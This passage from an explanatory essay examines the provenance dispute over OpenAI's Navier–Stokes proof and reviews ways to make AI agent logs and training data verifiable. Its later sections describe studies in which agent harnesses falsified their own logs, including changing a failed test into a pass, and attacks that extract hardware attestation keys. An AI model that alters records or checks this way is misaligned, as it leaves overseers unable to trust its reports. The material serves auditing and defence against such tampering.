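First Proof's questions contained hints that an open problem would lack. Solvers knew that each question had an answer and that somebody had proved it in about five pages, so they could abandon an approach that looked likely to take fifty. Some questions also indicated the answer. Schwartz's problem asked for a proof that $\sqrt{3}$ is the right number, so no system had to discover it.

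Knowing in advance whether the answer is yes or no can save a lot of time. The question in Problem 7 of the second round was whether a certain kind of geometric object can always be shrunk continuously to a point. Sucharit Sarkar and his co-authors had spent two or three hours trying to prove a property that would have suggested the answer was yes. Then they looked for a counterexample and found one immediately. The wording of Sarkar's question did not give away the answer, as "Prove that this can fail" would have.

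The choice of question can also help the AI. The First Proof mathematicians say identifying their lemmas as crucial steps in larger works took significant effort. An AI that proves such a lemma hasn't shown that it would have thought to state it.

These hints come from the target work, so strictly speaking they are leaks. They matter a great deal for judging whether AI can do research unaided, but less for the narrower question of who originated a proof, because it is possible to know that a five-page proof exists without knowing what is in it.

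### Questions that work only once

Once the answers are released, they can appear in search results and in the training data of later models. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) describes testing a system called Ansatz on the third-round problems, whose solutions came out on 14 October. The researchers ran Ansatz offline and removed the contributors' statements from the input. Such a test again depends on a sandbox, and on knowing that the model's training ended before the release. During the official test, three of the five systems could search the web, since the answers were not yet online.

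Abouzaid and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician might create and answer only a few suitable new questions a year. Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred unpublished problems, and keeps nearly all of them private so that it can reuse them instead of writing new ones. Outsiders therefore can't inspect most of the problems. OpenAI, whose models are tested on FrontierMath, funded the benchmark and has access to some of the problems and solutions.

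An unpublished proof can also reach an AI company through its users. A mathematician who works on a proof with a chatbot may leave most of it on the company's servers long before anything appears online, and the company may train on those sessions if the user's settings allow it. First Proof could ask a few dozen contributors to avoid this, but nobody can ask every mathematician who uses AI to do so. The dispute over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof centres on users' sessions.

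## The dispute over the inputs to OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

Late on 7 September 2026 Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, posted three results about fluid flow that he had found with Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic. About twelve hours later OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is more famous and in the same field. OpenAI had started work after hearing a rumour about the pair. Throughout their project, the pair had put their unpublished drafts into OpenAI's Codex.

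### The problem and the checked proof

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid with viscosity, or internal friction. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can develop a singularity, or blowup, where its speed at some point becomes unlimited within a finite time. Charles Fefferman's official statement of the problem lists four claims that would settle it. Under A and B the motion always stays smooth, while under C and D, which both allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid, it can break down. OpenAI's agents proved C and D. In their solution, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that spirals inwards, stretches and speeds up without limit, although its energy stays finite.

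OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then rewrote the proof in Lean, a language in which software checks every step. This certifies that the theorem is correct but does not show where the argument came from. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) notes that people still have to confirm that the Lean statement is the one mathematicians meant. Hansen's *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) argues that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. If so, anyone searching for borrowed ideas should examine both.

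Buckmaster, Alpöge and OpenAI all relied heavily on published work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who build a blowup from infinitely many layers. Tao describes each layer as a small, localised, rapidly varying correction to the flow. The slower layers amplify it exponentially until it dominates, just as the next layer starts to grow.

Each layer needs only a smooth force, but infinitely many smooth forces can add up to a rough one. A one-dimensional example shows why:

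$$f(x) = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} a_n \sin(2^n x).$$

Each derivative multiplies the $n$th term by $2^n$. If $a_n = 2^{-3n}$, the first two derivatives exist, but the terms of the third don't shrink, so their sum doesn't converge. If $a_n = 2^{-n^2}$, the terms shrink fast enough for every derivative to exist. The hard part is making the force's terms shrink this quickly while the fluid still speeds up without limit. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had achieved blowup only with rough forces, so the two later teams' work overlaps in the step to a smooth force.

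### What happened when

Buckmaster's statement and OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) agree on most of the dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Before August | Buckmaster and Alpöge make slow progress for most of a year, but prove blowup with a smooth force for flow through porous material | Buckmaster |
| 15 August | They obtain the same result for the Boussinesq equations and for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity | Buckmaster |
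| 22 August | They verify the new proof in Lean | Buckmaster |
| 28 August | OpenAI begins training a new internal model | OpenAI |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears that somebody has solved two Millennium problems, and starts its own effort | OpenAI |
| 3 September | Buckmaster writes to a mathematician at OpenAI about the rumour | Buckmaster |
| 5 September | OpenAI's agents finish their proof, about 88 hours after the first ones started | OpenAI |
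| 6 September | OpenAI completes the Lean check and speaks to Buckmaster twice | Both |
| 7 September | Buckmaster posts the pair's results and his statement | Buckmaster |
| 8 September | OpenAI publishes its proof | OpenAI |

They disagree more about the calls. Buckmaster says OpenAI first showed him a prompt and told him the model had simply received the problem statement. Later in the call, he learned that a whole team had worked on the problem, that Codex had written that prompt, and that the model had tried easier problems first. OpenAI took some time to confirm that it had sent its first prompt only in the past few days, after information about the pair's work had reached the company.

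He also says that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, twice asked to remove Alpöge from authorship. In TNW's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Bubeck replies that he meant only a paper on OpenAI's own proof and never asked to take Alpöge's name off Alpöge's work. This dispute over credit is separate from the one over the proof's inputs, which the pair's work could have affected in at least five ways.

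### The rumour

OpenAI acknowledges that a rumour prompted its effort. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was curious whether its own model could do the same, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). OpenAI says it then tried every open Millennium problem and a few others, so it apparently did not rely on knowing which ones somebody had solved.

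The rumour was also wrong. Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved a version of the Euler problem and believed they had a proof for an easier problem related to Navier–Stokes. The rumour was still useful because it suggested that current AI could solve problems of this difficulty, which made it reasonable to spend millions of dollars trying.

*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) compares this to computer security, where Anil Madhavapeddy has argued that a rumour of a bug is now enough for somebody to find it with agents. Tao worries that mathematicians will stop sharing promising ideas in response (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*).

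A rumour that a solution exists, like the wording of a First Proof question, is a hint that contains no mathematics, so the agents could still have originated the proof. A tip about the method would be much more serious. Buckmaster writes that Alpöge had heard that someone had passed information about their progress to OpenAI, but does not say what the information was. OpenAI denies having seen any of their work before they released it.

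The timing leaves open whether Buckmaster's e-mail influenced OpenAI's decision to concentrate on Navier–Stokes. OpenAI says that about 100 agents solved an Euler problem in roughly 50 hours, and that this persuaded it to make the change. If those agents started at the same time as the others, they finished on 3 September or early on the 4th. The e-mail reached OpenAI on the 3rd. It named no equation or method, but Buckmaster had given a talk in July on blowup in fluid equations (linked in theHigherGeometer, 2026), so a mathematician who read the e-mail could have guessed which Millennium problem the rumour was about.

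The Euler result is enough to explain the change of plan. The agents' logs would show when the agents found it, but not what OpenAI's staff told one another. An investigator would need the staff's messages from 1 to 5 September to learn that.

### The versions given to the agents

When OpenAI told Buckmaster that its proof used a force, he took it as "a bright red flag". He knew of almost nobody else taking that approach, and he did not think a model given only the problem statement would come up with it within days.

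OpenAI's answer is strong. It says it gave versions A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others. In the official wording, C and D are the versions that ask for a proof that the equations break down, and both permit a force. The agents therefore needed no inside information to consider using a force, and they could have got ideas for how to use it from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers, which were available.

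Buckmaster also reports hearing on the call that OpenAI had begun with the unforced problem. This may fit OpenAI's account, since A, B and the Euler problem its agents solved all involve no force. If groups were already working on C and D on 1 September, nothing OpenAI learned later that week can explain why they were allowed a force. If somebody added those groups on 4 September, an investigator would want to know why. The first prompts, with reliable timestamps, would show which happened. They are probably short, though OpenAI would also need to release the sessions in which staff had Codex write them.

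### The stored copy of the internet

The agents could run code and read what OpenAI calls a cached version of the internet. According to TNW, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown wrote that the agents ran on high-security clusters without live web access.

Buckmaster and Alpöge posted their papers two days after the agents had finished, so no copy of the web from before then could have included them. It could have included rumours about the pair, as well as Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that OpenAI's finished proof discusses Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's research. That is an ordinary use of published work, but it means that the agents did not start from the problem statement alone.

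OpenAI's announcement does not date the stored copy. An auditor would need that date, a digital fingerprint of the copy, and a list of the pages that agents opened. The auditor should also test the network block. OpenAI says it kept monitoring and isolation in place throughout, but Brown acknowledged that its monitors used to run only on released products, not during evaluations. TNW adds that no monitoring system caught an earlier incident involving a hijacked German wiki.

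### Steering by OpenAI's staff

Bubeck told Alpöge in a text message that the model had produced the proof "with very little human input". By OpenAI's own account, however, its staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches, used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group, and shared them with the others. They also moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and replaced the model with a further trained version during the run. The group that found the proof had received this kind of guidance.

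OpenAI says these follow-up prompts drew on the agents' own intermediate results. Bubeck adds that nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics, so they could not have contributed meaningfully to the mathematics. This makes detailed coaching unlikely, but it does less to rule out a tip, because somebody who knew that the pair was using smooth forces could have favoured the groups doing the same without understanding the details.

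The published manuscript lists "OPENAI" as its only author. *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026) objects that this makes it impossible to separate the staff's contributions from the agents'.

Logs would be most useful here, because an auditor could check whether an agent had already written down each idea in a follow-up prompt. If an idea first appeared in a prompt from the staff, its origin would need another explanation.

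An auditor could read those prompts, but not the whole record. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes, which would take one person more than 700 years to read at a normal speed without a break. AI reviewers would therefore have to do most of the reading, and they miss things. Releasing only the 2.7 million messages that the agents sent one another would not be enough. The agents produced about 48,000 tokens per message, so most of the output was presumably reasoning and code that no other agent received.

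### Training on users' sessions

On 6 September Buckmaster asked whether the model had been trained on the pair's Codex sessions or had access to them. OpenAI told him that the model "did not look up user data". He asked again about training and got no answer, and *your data never left your computer* (2026) observes that he could do nothing except ask.

The answer he did get covers only the run, as would the agents' logs. If the drafts were in the training data, removing names would not have helped, because the mathematics would still be there.

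Whether OpenAI was allowed to train on the sessions depends on the type of account. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on what individuals type into ChatGPT and Codex unless they opt out, but by default it does not train on data from business customers or its API. ConductAtlas (2026) lists ChatGPT Edu, the version for universities, among the services excluded from training by default.

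Opting out also has exceptions. If a user rates an answer with a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Codex has a separate setting for full environments, which ChatGPT's privacy settings do not affect, so a researcher could easily assume, wrongly, that one setting covered everything.

Live Science reports that it is unclear which kind of account the pair had. Buckmaster says he paid a large OpenAI bill from his research funds, which could fit several plans. Scientific American reports that the pair thought their prompts were private. The pair could clear up part of the uncertainty by publishing their account types and settings.

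OpenAI has made two public statements about training, and the second sounds much stronger but covers less. The first was in its 8 September announcement. OpenAI gave the second to the New York Times the following evening, and Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes it.

| | 8 September | 9 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whose use | Buckmaster's and Alpöge's | Buckmaster's |
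| Which products | OpenAI's products in general | Codex |
| What kind of data | De-identified data derived from their use | Prompts |
| What period | Unlimited | The last two months |
| Influence on the models | Unlikely, but OpenAI "cannot rule out" that the data helped improve them | "Impossible" |

Both statements can be true. OpenAI may have checked its records between the two, or it may be certain about recent sessions and less sure about older ones.

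The two months before 9 September began on about 9 July, so they include the pair's breakthrough on 15 August and everything they wrote about it afterwards. If the second statement is accurate, the model did not learn the finished Euler proof from Buckmaster's Codex prompts. That is a substantial assurance, because the sessions from those months would have been the most useful to a competitor. Late in the project, the pair used GPT-6 Astra to write up and check their arguments, so it must have received most of the proof.

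But the collaboration began long before July, and its earlier work included the proof for porous material, which already used a smooth force. Buckmaster doesn't date that proof, so it may have come before or after 9 July. If it came before, prompts from outside the two months could have contained an idea for getting from a rough force to a smooth one, the step OpenAI's agents needed for Navier–Stokes.

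The second statement also does not mention Alpöge's sessions. It refers only to prompts, but a coding tool normally reads files too, and some of the drafts may have reached OpenAI that way. OpenAI probably meant to include the files, but it should say so.

OpenAI could explain why it chose two months. Perhaps user data takes at least that long to reach a training set. If so, OpenAI could publish the date of the newest user data in each version of the model. That date matters because the model was still in training while the agents worked. OpenAI could also search its training data for distinctive passages from the pair's drafts and let an outsider repeat the search. Outsiders would still have to trust that OpenAI had handed over the real training data, unless it had made unalterable records at the time.

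Another test would be to repeat the run with a model that had never trained on the pair's sessions. The stored copy of the internet would have to predate 7 September. Willison estimates that the whole effort would have cost $15 million at Astra's public prices, including about $6.5 million for the Navier–Stokes part. A success would show that the model did not need the drafts, but one failure would show very little because the first success may have been lucky.

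Buckmaster wrote, "I do not know whether our data was used," and added that he was not accusing anyone.

### How much the proofs resemble each other

OpenAI says the proofs differ significantly, and Altman wrote that the approaches appeared to be different. Buckmaster disputes this, according to Live Science. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, the model's Navier–Stokes proof did follow a method similar to the pair's, though Bubeck told reporters that the model had solved the Euler problem by totally different means.

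The Euler result is good evidence for OpenAI's account. OpenAI's agents found a blowup without any force. The pair had not done this, so the agents cannot have copied the proof from them. On 7 September Buckmaster mentioned only that some of the pair's unfinished work suggested a path to it. The agents might have picked up a partial idea, but that is less likely if their method is as different as Bubeck says.

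The Navier–Stokes proof and the pair's work both build on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, which is an innocent explanation for their similarity. As in the *Uniden* case, better evidence that the proof drew on the pair's work would be an unnecessary choice that appears in both but not in the earlier papers. The obvious place to look is the step to a smooth force. Specialists can start with the published papers, but they should also see the pair's older drafts, because the pair had been rewriting their proofs for weeks.

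Similar timing isn't suspicious in itself. Tao noted that a third group released work on Euler blowup at almost the same time "by sheer coincidence". The group had found a promising numerical candidate for a blowup, but not a full proof. OpenAI's timing was not a coincidence, but the company has attributed it to the rumour.

By Buckmaster's own account, OpenAI told him on 6 September that it had a proof of C and D, about 100 pages long. If it did, the proof existed before he and Alpöge had published anything, which supports OpenAI. The version OpenAI released is 166 pages long and came out after their papers. A copy of the Lean file with a date that outsiders could confirm would show whether the argument changed in between.

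### What has come out since

OpenAI says that during the talks it offered to let the pair see all of its prompts and, later, the proof. According to TNW, Bubeck also offered to share everything, including the human prompts, in his first message to Alpöge. This counts in OpenAI's favour, because a company that had put the pair's ideas into its prompts would have had good reason not to offer them. But OpenAI made the offer privately, while negotiating over a joint release, and Buckmaster had seen only one prompt, which he found misleading. Seeing the prompts also could not settle his question about training.

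In September TNW listed three things that could help settle the dispute: which products and plans the pair had used, whether OpenAI could train on that data, and whether it would release the agents' logs. OpenAI does not appear to have published the logs or the full set of prompts since then, and there is no sign of an outside audit. Live Science reports that Buckmaster called for an independent investigation, but his statement of 7 September contains no such request.

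In November Buckmaster and Alpöge went further than OpenAI had by proving blowup for the Navier–Stokes equations with no outside force, as Tao (2026) reports in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. They did the same for the Euler equations with Matei Coiculescu. Both proofs relied heavily on AI and have Lean versions.

The unforced Navier–Stokes result is stronger than OpenAI's, because the fluid breaks down solely through its own motion. The method is also different. Buckmaster and Alpöge used a computer to find an approximate solution that repeats the same pattern at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. Tao calls this one of the expected routes, and Buckmaster's July talk had covered closely related techniques.

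The November proofs show that Buckmaster and Alpöge, with AI, could solve the problem at this level, but they are not evidence about what OpenAI's model had learned by September. They also raise a smaller provenance question, because Buckmaster, Alpöge and Coiculescu already knew from OpenAI's 8 September announcement that an unforced Euler blowup existed. Bubeck says Buckmaster and Alpöge had also told him that they used internal Anthropic models for their earlier Euler proof. To certify where any of these proofs came from, Anthropic would have to answer the same questions about prompts and training data as OpenAI.

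## Tamper-evident logs and hardware attestation

If OpenAI published every log from its Navier–Stokes run, a sceptic could still ask whether anyone had edited them since September. The same doubt applies, on a smaller scale, to Blanchard's transcripts. Some methods let an outsider check a record without trusting the person who kept it. The methods for logs are old and need little computation, while those for training data are much newer and researchers have tried them only on small models.

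### Chaining the entries together

The basic tool is a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing one letter of the data gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same one. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint also covers the fingerprint before it. If $e(i)$ is the $i$th entry and $H$ is the hash function, then

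$$h(i) = H(h(i-1),\, e(i)).$$

A toy hash function makes this easy to follow by hand. Each entry is a number, the starting hash is $h(0) = 0$, and $H(h, e)$ is the last three digits of $37h + 101e$. Suppose a run has three entries: a prompt (14), a file the agent opened (52) and the agent's answer (31). The log's owner later replaces the 52 with 53, the number for a harmless file.

| Entry | Original | Fingerprint | Altered | Fingerprint |
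|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt | 14 | 414 | 14 | 414 |
| 2. File | 52 | 570 | 53 | 671 |
| 3. Answer | 31 | 221 | 31 | 958 |

The answer is the same in both versions, but its fingerprint changes because it depends on the previous fingerprint. Anyone who wrote down 221 can therefore tell that the log has changed. Because these fingerprints have only three digits, the owner could soon find a different file that also gives 570. Real fingerprints are usually 256 bits long, which makes such a search hopeless.

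The owner can recompute every fingerprint after the edit in moments, though, and an outsider who sees only the new version will find a consistent chain. The owner therefore has to record the last fingerprint somewhere outside their control before they have a reason to change anything. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists several ways to do this. A timestamping service can sign the fingerprint together with the time, the OpenTimestamps project can tie it to a blockchain, or the owner can add it to a public log.

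Publishing the fingerprint takes little effort and doesn't reveal the log's contents. If OpenAI had published one on 5 September, when its agents finished, it could now show that the log wasn't changed after Buckmaster posted his results two days later. A fingerprint published today would rule out only later edits. Long runs also need several timestamps, because a single one at the end of an 88-hour run wouldn't rule out edits made during the run.

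### Proving that one message is in the log

Showing somebody a single entry from a chain is awkward, because the checker needs everything after that entry to recompute the last fingerprint. A Merkle tree avoids this. The owner fingerprints every message, then combines the fingerprints in pairs and fingerprints each pair, repeating until only one fingerprint, the root, is left. To prove that a message belongs to the log, the owner reveals the message and the fingerprint it was paired with at each level, and the checker uses them to recompute the root.

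Each level halves the number of fingerprints, so a log of $n$ messages needs about $\log_2 n$ of them. For the 2.7 million messages in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run, a count that Willison quotes, 22 are enough, since $2^{21}$ is about 2.1 million and $2^{22}$ about 4.2 million. At 32 bytes each, they take up 704 bytes, and all the other messages stay hidden. (Short messages need some random characters added first. Otherwise, anyone could fingerprint a guess such as "yes" and see whether it matches.)

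Tamper-evident logs are proven technology. *Right to History* (2026) describes how Certificate Transparency uses Merkle trees to log billions of website certificates. Such a log can also prove that a newer version only adds to the older one, which stops its operator from showing different histories to different people.

OpenAI could use a Merkle proof to show Buckmaster that a particular staff prompt was in the log. But he wants to know whether anything from his work with Alpöge reached the model, and the proof's 22 fingerprints cannot show that something is absent. Somebody would have to search every message, and the search would be conclusive only if the log were complete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which combines hash chains, Merkle trees and outside timestamps for AI agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

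### Events that never reached the log

The software that runs an agent, often called a harness, usually writes the log as well. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the coding agent aider and then made aider falsify its own log. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in 14 others it inserted a sentence that the model never wrote. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs, because it protects entries only after the harness has written them.

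Harnesses also lose log entries by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, rejects some model replies, such as those with several tool calls, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. This happened in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. A rejected call returns nothing to the model, so this fault would rarely hide a leak, but the logs looked complete. Dai and colleagues had AI models examine the code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

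Dai and colleagues' remedy is a second log that the harness cannot write to. It records everything that passes between the harness and the model, every process the agent starts, and every file it changes. A program compares the two logs in both directions. They tested this on 84 new runs, with the comparison rules fixed beforehand. The comparison caught 64 of 66 planted alterations and raised no false alarms about added or changed text. In an earlier test, it caught 109 of 115 alterations, but under the exceptions named in advance it also flagged 37 of 115 honest logs.

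Recording only the model's side would not have been enough. In another experiment, the harness changed a failed test result to a pass before it reached the model or the log, so the record of the model's messages contained the false result. The record of processes showed the original result, which revealed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

The company that supplies the model can also corroborate the log. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's own copies of 708 model calls, and every one matched the second log exactly. This works when one company runs the agent and another supplies the model. OpenAI did both for Navier–Stokes, so its stored copies would not be independent.

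The network gateway is an especially useful place to record provenance. If all traffic from the sandbox has to pass through one machine, that machine can log everything a script downloads, even if the data never enters the model's context. The gateway has to decrypt the traffic, or it will record little more than which sites the agent contacted. Its log also won't cover files that were in the sandbox from the start, so the operator should publish their hashes before the run. Somebody other than the operator should run the gateway or at least keep a copy of its log.

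Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, shows why supporting a claim about an agent takes more evidence than refuting it. One download in the gateway's log disproves "the agent received nothing from outside", but supporting that claim requires a record that would have caught any download. Zhao recommends settling four things before anyone examines the evidence: the exact rule, the actions and dates it covers, which records will decide the matter and who writes them, and how to reach a verdict. If an hour of the gateway's log is missing, the auditor should call the claim undecidable for that hour instead of assuming nothing happened.

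### Runs that nobody reported

Even a perfect log of one run contains nothing about other runs. A developer could run an agent with the target work among its files, learn which step matters most, and then start a clean run with a prompt that suggests looking at that step. The log of the clean run would be complete and accurate, but the prompt would look like ordinary good advice.

The log of a single run also doesn't show whether that run was selected from many. If each run has a 1% chance of matching a known answer by luck, the chance of at least one match in 100 independent runs is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

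Registering runs in advance would help expose discarded ones. Before each run, the developer publishes a numbered entry with hashes of the prompt, the files and the model's weights, then adds the log's final hash afterwards. If the developer discards a run, its entry remains with no result. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that cheap experiments need preregistration more than expensive ones do. It also asks researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, though this disclosure still depends on their honesty.

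*Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) describes a study that used software to enforce its registered plan. The command that started an experiment would not run if the plan had changed, and the researchers recorded every run. They attempted one part of the study five times, then reported it as missing under a rule they had set before the last attempt. This is good practice, but anyone who controls the command can run a copy of it elsewhere.

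A registry would be harder to evade if another company controlled access to the model and refused to start unregistered runs. A developer that owns both the model and the computers could still evade the registry. First Proof dealt with this problem in its second round by running every system itself.

### Signed measurements from hardware

Some processors can isolate a program from the rest of the machine and sign a statement of which program they loaded. Engineers call the protected area a trusted execution environment, and the signed statement is an attestation. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, used one to prove that an agent's answers had passed through a published safety filter. It works like this:

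1. When the program loads, the platform computes a fingerprint of it, called the measurement.
2. The program receives a user's request, runs the agent behind the filter, and fingerprints the request and the answer together.
3. The platform signs a document that contains both fingerprints. The signing key belongs to the platform's supplier, which was Amazon in this experiment and would be Intel for some other systems.
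4. The user checks the signature, fingerprints the published program to see whether it matches the measurement, and does the same for the request and answer.

Jin and colleagues tried changing a line of the filter, a byte of the signed document, and the answer. The checks caught all 210 attempts. The protected version took 25–38% longer to respond and needed a server that cost about 18 times as much, though still only 19 cents an hour.

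The same method could certify a recorder instead of a safety filter. If the measured program is public and logs every message before passing it on, auditors can study its code instead of trusting whoever runs it. But Jin and colleagues let the developer load the agent after the measurement to keep its instructions private. This would be a serious gap for provenance, because the private instructions could contain the target work. The recorder would have to fingerprint them too, and an auditor would have to read them.

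An attestation also covers only what runs inside the protected area. Jin and colleagues' agent called GPT-5.1 over the internet, so the attestation could not show which weights produced the reply. Running a large model inside that area requires graphics processors with the same protection. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reported that current systems protected only one graphics processor at a time. By August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) described machines that protect several and encrypt the links between them, but a large training run uses thousands.

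SecurityWeek reports that researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology broke these protections by attaching equipment to the machine and extracting secret signing keys from Intel and AMD systems. With the keys, an attacker can run AI software outside the protected area and still present a valid attestation. The attack requires physical access, so it is less of a concern for a customer who rents a computer from a large cloud company. But a company certifying its own AI's work on its own computers already has that access. An attestation is therefore more trustworthy if a different company controls physical access to the computers.

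### What software companies already do

Software companies have a similar problem, because a user who installs a program wants to know that it came from the published source code and that nobody tampered with it on the way. Two systems, in-toto and SLSA, are now established ways to provide evidence of both.

With in-toto, a project's owner signs a plan that lists each step, such as testing and packaging, and who may carry it out. Whoever performs a step signs fingerprints of its input and output files. The user's software then checks that each step started with the files the previous one produced. If somebody replaces a file between testing and packaging, the fingerprints will not match.

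SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades the evidence for how a program was built. Its basic build levels are:

- Level 1: the producer supplies a record of the build, including what went into it.
- Level 2: a hosted build service creates and signs the record.
- Level 3: the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing key away from the project's own build instructions.

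The higher levels remove the record from the developer's control, much as Dai and colleagues' second log removes it from the harness's control. Even at Level 3, though, SLSA requires only a best effort at listing everything the build used. The record also normally starts with finished source code, so a programmer who pastes in somebody else's code and then builds the program properly will get a flawless SLSA record. To cover how the code originated, the record would have to include the agent's run as an earlier step, with its prompts, files and model as inputs and the new code and log as outputs.

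GitHub has built part of this for Copilot's cloud agent, which writes code on GitHub's computers. Each change the agent submits links to a session log of its reasoning and tool use, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). The agent also signs its changes (GitHub, *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits*, 2026), so a customer can't easily alter one and still present it as the agent's work. Outsiders have to trust GitHub that the log is complete, but GitHub is at least a different party from the customer who submits the code.

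The session log also highlights code that matches a public repository and links to the original (GitHub, *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing*, 2026). This check has all the weaknesses of a similarity test, but it runs while the agent works and keeps the result with the log. For this agent, GitHub can flag matching code but not block it.

Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) presents free software for controlling agents as they run. *Governing AI Agents at Runtime* reports that the toolkit keeps Merkle-based audit records. If the company running the agent also holds the only copy of those records, it could rewrite them undetected, as it could with any log it keeps itself.

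No settled format exists for exchanging such records. *Agent Action Receipts* (Sahu, 2026) proposes one and cites at least seven other drafts. One of those, *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026), includes an optional field for whether a sandbox was active. Whoever signs the receipt fills in that field, so it is only as trustworthy as the signer.

### Proving what a model trained on

None of these methods covers what the model learned in training. A hardware attestation can identify the exact weights that ran but not the text used to train them.

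Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a way for a developer to prove which data produced a model. The developer gives a verifier the data, the code and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. The verifier then makes four main checks:

- The starting weights and the order of the data must follow from a fingerprint of the whole dataset. Changing one character would give a different order, so the developer can't train a model and invent a suitable dataset afterwards.
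- Each checkpoint should show slight memorisation of the data that came just before it.
- The weights should not jump suddenly between checkpoints, which could mean that the developer joined two training runs together or hid some of the data.
- When the verifier repeats a few segments of the training, the results should come close to the developer's checkpoints.

The memorisation test relies on an effect that Choi and colleagues found in several small models. If $L(d, W)$ is how surprising a model with weights $W$ finds a passage $d$, and $\bar{L}(W)$ is its average surprise at text that the developer held back from training, then

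$$M(d, W) = \bar{L}(W) - L(d, W).$$

This value usually rises sharply right after the model trains on the passage and then slowly falls. A developer who falsely claims to have trained on some data will not be able to show this rise.

The new tests added only 1.3% to the compute used for training when the verifier sampled 1% of the data. Repeating segments takes more compute on top of that, and the verifier is more likely to catch a false claim if it repeats more of them.

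The method is weakest at detecting undeclared data, which is the worry for provenance. The verifier can't run the memorisation test on a text they don't know about. Repeating a segment can reveal additions, as it did when Choi and colleagues added 5% programming code to one segment of a model's ordinary web text. But if a developer hides a document in one of 1,000 segments and the verifier repeats ten at random, the chance of picking the right one is 1%. The document might also be too small to make a visible difference, which is why Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet detect copyright violations.

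Auditing is easier when the auditor suspects a particular text, because they can test every checkpoint for signs that the model memorised it. Buckmaster and Alpöge could supply their drafts for such a test, though it could miss a faint or reworded trace. Choi and colleagues also exclude reinforcement learning because its data does not exist before training starts, but developers now use it heavily.

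### Newer proofs of training

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) presents the most practical successor so far, a system tested on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. At each update, the system records fingerprints of the data and of the model before and after, and links them in a hash chain. It also repeats about 1% of the updates, chosen at random, to check that the declared data produces the declared change. On the largest model, the system made training at most 19% slower. Unlike the memorisation test, it can reliably detect added data in the amounts needed to tamper with a model's behaviour.

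A single document is still hard to catch. If a developer secretly swaps one into an update and records the original data instead, a system that repeats each update with a probability of 1% will miss the swap 99% of the time. The developer would have to tamper with about 300 updates before the chance of detecting at least one swap reached 95%. Checking more updates would improve detection but slow training further.

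The practical version also depends on a disguised program that runs on the developer's machine and signs the records. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't forge the program's behaviour, which is a weaker guarantee than the mathematics of hash functions provides. The system needs access to the finished weights, so it doesn't cover models that a company offers only as an online service. It also doesn't work for models that have already finished training.

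A zero-knowledge proof would avoid the need to trust such a program, because it lets a verifier check that a calculation was carried out correctly without seeing the data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes one design, ZkAudit, in which a developer publishes fingerprints of the dataset and the weights and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. An auditor can then request a calculation on the hidden data, such as a search for a passage, and receive a proof that the answer is correct.

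The difficulty is speed. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million weights, and even talkie has 1,300 times as many. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls limited fine-tuning the natural place to start, because it changes only a small added part of the model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) ties such proofs to a declared dataset. That could be useful if the concern is users' sessions and the developer adds them only during fine-tuning, but it would not cover anything from pretraining.

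Even with a proof, a search for the exact wording of Buckmaster's drafts would miss a paraphrase.

### Keeping the contents confidential

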